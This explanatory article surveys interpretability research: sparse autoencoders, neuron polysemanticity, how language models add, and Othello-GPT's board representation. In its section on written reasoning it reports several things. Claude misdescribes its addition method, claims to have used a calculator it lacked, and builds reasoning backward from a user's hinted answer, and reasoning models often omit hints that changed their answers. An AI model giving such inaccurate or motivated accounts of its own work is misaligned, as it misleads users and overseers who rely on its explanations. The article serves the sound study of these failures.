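Researchers choose the number of latents, and the features they find depend on that number. In a larger autoencoder, one latent often splits into several. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for its letters, its digits, and passages that encode ordinary text. It's hard to say which autoencoder has found the network's real features, or whether a final list exists.

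The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) studied the direction that makes a chat model refuse a request. Autoencoders trained on chats were much better at breaking it down into a few understandable latents than those trained on general web text. Even very large autoencoders lack latents for some concepts the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in an autoencoder with 34 million latents.

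Finding interpretable latents doesn't show that the network learned those features in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "activity" related to social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

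In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) note that nobody had yet measured how autoencoder latents and ordinary neurons differ in separating one concept from another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of latents, which removed one of the main reasons for preferring latents.

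### The classic examples, read again

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and his co-authors misread both classic examples.

They had relied partly on feature visualization, which alters a picture step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the new account of what went wrong. InceptionV1's training photos contained so many cats and dogs that the altered pictures picked up whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to stay close to how real photos activate the neuron, and they also looked at what suppresses the neuron.

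The cat-and-car neuron then looked like a detector for V shapes. It responded to the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the noses of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats or cars" because it also predicts the responses to flames and water.

The "dog" neurons in the other example turned out to respond to things that are symmetrical and face the camera, such as a car seen from the front. The team traced the signal and removed connections, and found that it later split between a circuit for cars and a circuit for dogs. Superposition would require some later part of the network to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata says no later part does this.

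He acknowledges that InceptionV1's deep layers are messy, even when he retrains the original architecture, and he blames the architecture. He reports that in newer designs that are no larger and use the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. This held for versions of the newer network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all kinds of car where a larger version had many for particular cars.

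To test this further, his team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. According to 高, all 10 were interpretable. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that each detected curves at a different angle. This is some evidence against superposition, though not the hardest test of it, because curves appear in almost every photo and the three-feature example shows that overlapping features helps only when they are rare.

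The superposition hypothesis may also be right about one part of a network and wrong about another. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that language models overlap features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer shares, but not in the neurons. It reasons that the stream needs compression more, and that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers could interpret neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the overlapping features in the stream.

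### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata roughly estimates how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, based on preliminary audits. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its input. One sum, the gate, first passes through a function that keeps negative values close to zero. The other can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two directions poles and examines each separately. By this estimate, about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

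Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that activates positively for ships and negatively for tax law represents two concepts, but each of its poles represents only one.

The treatment of weak activations matters even more. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines. Suppose that such a neuron fires on 100 tokens in a sample of text, with these made-up activations:

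| Subject of the text | Tokens | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 5 | 10 |
| Other voyages | 15 | 4 |
| Steam engines | 80 | 2 |

The neuron responds to one concept if researchers count only activations of at least half the maximum, and to two related concepts if they count the strongest 20% of its activations. If they count every activation, it responds mostly to steam engines.

Cammarata acknowledges this problem. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He also thinks the exact score matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That seems right, but whether things are "related" is also a judgment, and someone looking for a connection between two subjects can usually find one.

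Other papers, including *NeuronScope* (2026), still report that polysemantic neurons are common. *NeuronScope* splits each neuron's activations into several groups by meaning before describing the neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, and that different concepts tend to occupy separate ranges of activation. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations could therefore make a neuron appear to respond to only one concept, because it discards the ranges for the others.

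*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes two harsher replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could label 90% of a model's parts without knowing how the model works.

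### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how much weak activations matter. At each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If weak activations do little, ignoring them when counting a neuron's functions is somewhat justified.

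By Bushnaq's standard, a 2.9% increase in loss may be larger than it sounds, since developers of large models use a great deal of computing power to achieve small reductions in loss. The share of neurons kept also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the test left untouched one shared expert that is active for every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. However, when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to hold the loss increase within 2.9%.

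The reply, a first post by little-known authors, repeated the test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, but tracing a single prediction in them involves more neurons.

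Part of the sparsity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed very selective when tested only on the tokens the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not made this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

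Next, Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's functions by its connections. They traced which earlier neurons drove it in each context and which later parts of the network used its output, then grouped similar circuits into "modes". Texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron's circuits are similar in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic even by this definition. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

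AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that ablation had caused, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
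- **Writing.** The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because a vague description can also score well. For example, one neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the subject is inequality, but the description "writing about wealth" would also separate most of its passages from random text. Simulation is harder because the description has to be precise enough to predict which token the neuron fires on and how strongly. The writing test is good evidence for a different reason, which is that the description has to work on text that wasn't used to produce it.

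How far the results extend depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes testing gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to make it break its rules. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, where a model may do something its developers have never seen. The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

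### What a neuron adds

A neuron can fire for unrelated reasons and still have a single effect, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of the same vector, w, to the residual stream. If w mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both at once.

To read w, they used the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie's *J-space, open models*, most of which an AI model wrote, explains the calculation plainly. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the results over many prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying w by J, and then by the weights that produce the logits, shows which tokens the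 neuron typically makes more or less likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic based on its inputs, but its output is "John" both times. An earlier automated description, based on what activates the neuron, did not mention John.

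The 1% figure therefore measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It concerns only mixtures within one contribution, so a neuron with many unrelated triggers can still pass. The lens also expresses everything in tokens, which works better for "John" than for a property with no short name. And because it averages over prompts, it could miss an effect that w has only in a particular context.

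The same study addressed the worry that facts are spread over too many neurons to follow. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. When Shone and Dunlap moved a neuron's output to other layers, the output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons are easy to describe but don't match any human concept. Cammarata's example is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". Later in training, it also responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches.

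Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But the first connection is in spelling and the second is in meaning, and no human concept includes all three. Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic. Knowing that it responded to "iy" and "diy" would not be enough to predict the next step, because the neuron might just as well have come to respond to other words containing those letters.

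A concept normally helps people with cases they haven't seen. Someone who understands "V shape" can say whether the InceptionV1 neuron should respond to a new picture. The description of the "iy" neuron is closer to a history of what the neuron learned. That description can still be accurate and useful, and the neuron isn't "alien" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because people can understand it with help. The percent-sign neuron is in between, because it combines familiar ideas very precisely, but nobody has needed a concept for that one symbol in that one kind of argument.

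A failure to find a description is equally hard to interpret. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it might look unrelated to this researcher, but a physicist would recognize the pattern.

In Goodfire's tests, AI agents wrote the descriptions and a model judged whether they predicted a neuron's firing. A language model may easily use a description that combines a spelling with the meaning of an abbreviation. Measuring how well people could use the descriptions to predict the same neurons' firing would require a separate experiment.

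## How language models add numbers, and what Claude said about its own method

Good descriptions of a model's neurons or features don't explain how those parts work together. Addition is a convenient case to study because most people know a method for it and researchers can check what a part does on every pair of two-digit numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They also asked Claude how it got the answer, and its description did not match the method they had traced.

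### Building an attribution graph

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It relies on transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If xᵏ is the residual stream at layer k, the features there have the activations

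aᵏ = J(Eᵏxᵏ),

where Eᵏ is a matrix of trained weights and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer m is

ŷᵐ = Σ_{k ≤ m} Dᵏᵐaᵏ,

where each Dᵏᵐ is another trained matrix. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

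To build an attribution graph for one prompt, the researchers do the following:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features. Wherever the prediction differs from the real output, they add an error term to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If feature s has activation aₛ and a total connection of w to feature t, its contribution is aₛw. With attention fixed, the input to t is just the sum of such contributions.
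4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change features in Claude itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to use a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step route.

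### Two paths to 95

For "36+59=", the graph contained two main paths, with a third of intermediate precision between them:

- **Size.** Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates features for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.

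The two results together give 95, since the next closest number ending in 5 is 85. The size estimate can therefore be several units off without causing a mistake.

The combination feature works like one entry in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs it. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect sums ending in 5 directly from the last digits. Let p(6) be the contribution of a first number ending in 6, and q(9) that of a second number ending in 9. The feature must activate for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so p(6) + q(9) and p(7) + q(8) must both exceed the threshold. But the same four contributions make up p(6) + q(8) and p(7) + q(9), so at least one of those totals must exceed it too. The feature would then also activate for a sum ending in 4 or 6. Separate features for "6 and 9" and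 "7 and 8" avoid this, and a later feature can activate when either of them does.

Many people have also memorized the sums of single digits, so Claude's method differs from the school method mainly in how it handles the tens. Someone who carries needs the result from the ones column before finishing the tens column, whereas Claude's two paths run in parallel.

The interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. With the 6 suppressed, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. With the 9 suppressed, adding 6 and 6 would have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

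The answer 98 is weak evidence against carrying, because a person who carried would also get 98 for 39 + 59. It is better evidence that the estimate of the sum's size did not change. A better test would be to replace the feature for "6 and 9" with one for a pair that needs no carry, such as "1 and 2". The model should then answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92, if it uses parallel paths, and 83 if it carries.

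Claude also uses the "6 and 9" feature outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 and 9" changed the prediction to 1998. For "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude used the sum of 4 and 5 as an intermediate result and answered 27.

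### The carrying method that Claude described

After Claude answered in one word, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers also made a graph for this longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer.

Claude described a correct way to add, but as far as the graph shows, it was not the method the model used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had no such guide for learning how to add numbers in a single pass. Its explanation therefore need not match its method.

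This is one example from one model, so it can't show how often such explanations are wrong. The graph is also incomplete. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7%, and a carrying step could in principle exist in the part it misses. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War therefore left out how Claude had identified 1945 as the right answer.

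Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes. The labels they give to features can also be wrong. The team first concluded from ordinary text that the "6 and 9" feature detects any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only after plotting its activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a check that is impossible for most features.

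### Helices and heuristics

Other researchers have described addition in language models in terms that sound quite different. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that these models represent a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

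The line represents the number's size. The circle with T = 10 represents its last digit, and the circle with T = 2 represents whether it is odd or even. The model stores a linear transformation of these nine values.

To test whether language models represent numbers as a helix, researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. In GPT-J, patching in the actual activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing all of them. For some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, a generic nine-part summary of the activations worked better than the helix, so GPT-J probably represents more about a number than the helix captures.

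In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, after the angle-adding method found in small networks. But they could not isolate how the MLP layers produce the third helix from the first two, the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so their evidence for the representations is much stronger than for the algorithm.

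In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied arithmetic in the same models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". Summarizing that work in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) write that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or with a certain remainder. No neuron computes the sum, but together they favor the right answer.

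Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. They took problems that a model solved in one format and got wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes. The result supports a shared mechanism, but less strongly than it seems to, because the copied activations may simply contain the finished answer. A probe can already decode the answer at about the layers where the copying begins.

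The helix and the heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active when the result ends in 5 follows a heuristic about remainders. Its activation also rises and falls with a period of 10, so a wave with a threshold describes it well. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude that resemble the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted with waves, but also features for sums that start with 9, which these waves don't describe.

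### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where moving halfway around would give the same answer.

They first located where the model combines the month and the number. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping in the input month from another prompt produced the matching answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, that success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping in the output month began to work.

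Next, the researchers copied activations between different tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made Llama answer "February" to a question about months, and activations from "six months after August" made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. For month questions that Llama normally got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations still produced the right sum in 63% of trials. In those cases, Llama had failed to convert the sum to a month.

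Unlike the small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, Llama first computes the ordinary sum, as a person might. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model then gets from 14 to February.

Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the layer's other neurons to zero instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle. Without the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moves to neighboring answers that are odd when the sum is even, or even when it is odd.

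The researchers also set the circles directly to the position of a different sum. The answer changed as predicted, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, whose summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### Differences between models and between methods

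Some of these accounts differ because the models' neurons work differently. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting point and another that depends mainly on the number to add. Multiplying the two is a direct way to get the products that adding angles requires. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply sums this way, and the argument for Claude's table-like features doesn't apply to neurons that multiply.

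How a model adds also depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama-3.1 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it can write a two-digit sum in one step. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time, from the left. A model that writes sums this way must account for carries from columns it has not yet written.

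Wen and colleagues found that Qwen represents the amount carried into a column as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The amount coming into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the amount were 0.98 or 1.02, a small internal error could put it on the wrong side of 1 and make the digit wrong by one. Qwen's mistakes were concentrated where the amount was close to a whole number. A person adding from right to left doesn't have this problem, because each carry is a whole number.

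Other disagreements come from the methods used. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to activations, Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the patterns they respond to, and Anthropic's team traced features that a transcoder had learned. Each method tends to produce a description in its own units, whether waves, neurons or features. The first two teams studied the same models, so a difference between models can't explain why one described "trigonometry" and the other "a bag of heuristics". These two teams still disagree on whether one algorithm coordinates the parts, and fitting single neurons more closely will not settle that.

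### Why number representations differ

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined where the circles come from. They applied a Fourier transform to the vectors that models look up for number tokens and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tried. They found the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

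A Fourier transform can find a wave with period 10 in a model's representation of numbers even if the model does not separate them by their last digit. Suppose a model represented each two-digit number as its last digit plus B times its tens digit. With B = 0.01, all numbers ending in 8 would lie close together. With B = 1, the numbers 19, 28 and 37 would share the value 10, so the last digit could not be recovered from it. The transform would find the wave in both cases, because the average value for each last digit would still differ.

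Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect). The table shows scores for transformers with 300 million weights, trained on altered versions of the same text.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
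| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random | About 0 |

The waves looked nearly the same in all six cases. The words and other numbers that appear near a number made its last digit readable.

The optimizer, the rule for updating weights, also affected the scores. With the unchanged text, a transformer scored 85.4 using Muon and 72.1 using the more common AdamW, though another architecture, Mamba-2, did slightly better with AdamW. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had stronger waves than the transformer but scored near zero until the researchers added connections like a transformer's residual stream.

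In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the model consistently learned to represent numbers as circles. When the tokenizer split long numbers into blocks of three digits, the model had to add each block modulo 1,000, and it learned clean circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number was a single token, the representation varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. Training in base 15 instead of base 10 led to circles with periods of 3, 5 and 15.

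These results explain how two models can both add well but represent numbers differently. They also show that a Fourier plot alone is poor evidence that a model uses circles to calculate. The evidence for the helix and the Llama circles is better because when researchers altered them, the models' answers changed.

### Written reasoning and the cues it leaves out

Claude answered 36 + 59 first and then explained its method. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the text can affect the answer, but it may not describe everything else that affected it.

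In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its text said. In another, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

In the third case, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had calculated 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made Claude less likely to write 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result. The researchers had a good idea beforehand of what they would find, which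 made the false reasoning easier to detect than if they had not known what to look for.

Researchers can also detect when a model's stated reasoning omits a cue that influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. They add a hint to the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". They reviewed 426 explanations in which a model had followed such a bias, and only one mentioned it.

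In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These tests can prove that an explanation omitted a cause, but they can't show how the model used the hint. The graph of the cosine problem partly showed this.

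### Can models report their internal states?

Claude explained its method of addition wrongly, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) found evidence that models have some ability to report what happens inside them. Researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The researchers could check the answers because they knew which concept they had added. A model also can't get the answer by imitating what people usually say.

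In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If the two paths for 36 + 59 are part of that automatic processing, Claude could not have accessed them when asked how it added the numbers. Nobody has shown this for Haiku, but it would explain why a model can report an injected concept and still misdescribe how it adds.

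### People also misreport their reasons

People can also be wrong about why they did something, so comparing Claude with an ideally self-aware person would be unfair. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

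Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with common beliefs about what causes such behavior. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Anthropic suggested something similar about Claude, which described its own method of adding as the one people usually use.

People can describe some of their mental processes more accurately than others. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that reports are more reliable when people describe what they are holding in mind while they do a task. For example, someone adding numbers can usually report carrying a 1, because they have to remember it for a moment, but can't say how they recalled that 6 + 9 is 15.

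Claude's one-word answer is more like that act of recall than like working through a sum on paper. But a person who didn't know how they had recalled 15 would probably say they just knew it, whereas Claude described a series of steps.

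## A model of Othello games that tracks the board in its own terms

A model that continues a list of moves in the board game Othello depends on the positions and colors of the discs, which never appear in its input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists and found that its activations encode the state of the board. They concluded that the encoding was complicated, but later work showed that it is simple. The 2022 paper's simplest probes had failed because they were trained to detect a human concept the model doesn't use.

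### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each color in the center, and Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's color. A player with no such move misses a turn. One move can therefore flip discs several squares away, and the list of moves doesn't record which ones.

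Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. Li and colleagues didn't give it the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

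### Reading and editing the board

For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether it was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of neurons, so it can do some of the computation itself. The table gives the lowest error rate across the model's layers.

| Probe | Othello-GPT | Untrained network |
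|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues inferred that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

They then tested whether the model uses this board representation to predict moves. They chose one disc, such as a white one, and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as black. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which the model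 could not have memorized in training.

The same edits can explain a single prediction. The researchers changed each square in turn and recorded how much less likely the predicted move became. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Importance scores for the input could not have shown this, because they would have rated earlier moves rather than squares.

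### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda started from the model's neurons and noticed that some fired on every other move. One neuron fired on odd-numbered moves if a certain square was white and its diagonal neighbor was black, and on even-numbered moves if the colors were reversed. The pattern made sense once Nanda described the discs by player instead of color. In both cases, the disc on the square belonged to the opponent and the one on its diagonal neighbor belonged to the player about to move.

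In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The best of these probes was right 99.6% of the time, while linear probes for black and white reached 75.0% and nonlinear ones 98.7%.

Two moves show the difference. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which encloses D5 against E5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which encloses D5 on the diagonal against E4 and turns it white again.

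| Position | To move | D5, human label | D5, model's label | D4, human label | D4, model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| After C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| After C6 | Black | white | yours | black | mine |

(The model has no activations until it receives the first move, so the first row only shows what its label would be.)

D5 flips twice and stays "yours" throughout. Any disc keeps this label when a move flips it, because it belonged to the opponent before the move and now belongs to the player who just moved, who has become the opponent. D4's label changes every turn even though nobody touches the disc. So the model's labels are not more stable than the human ones.

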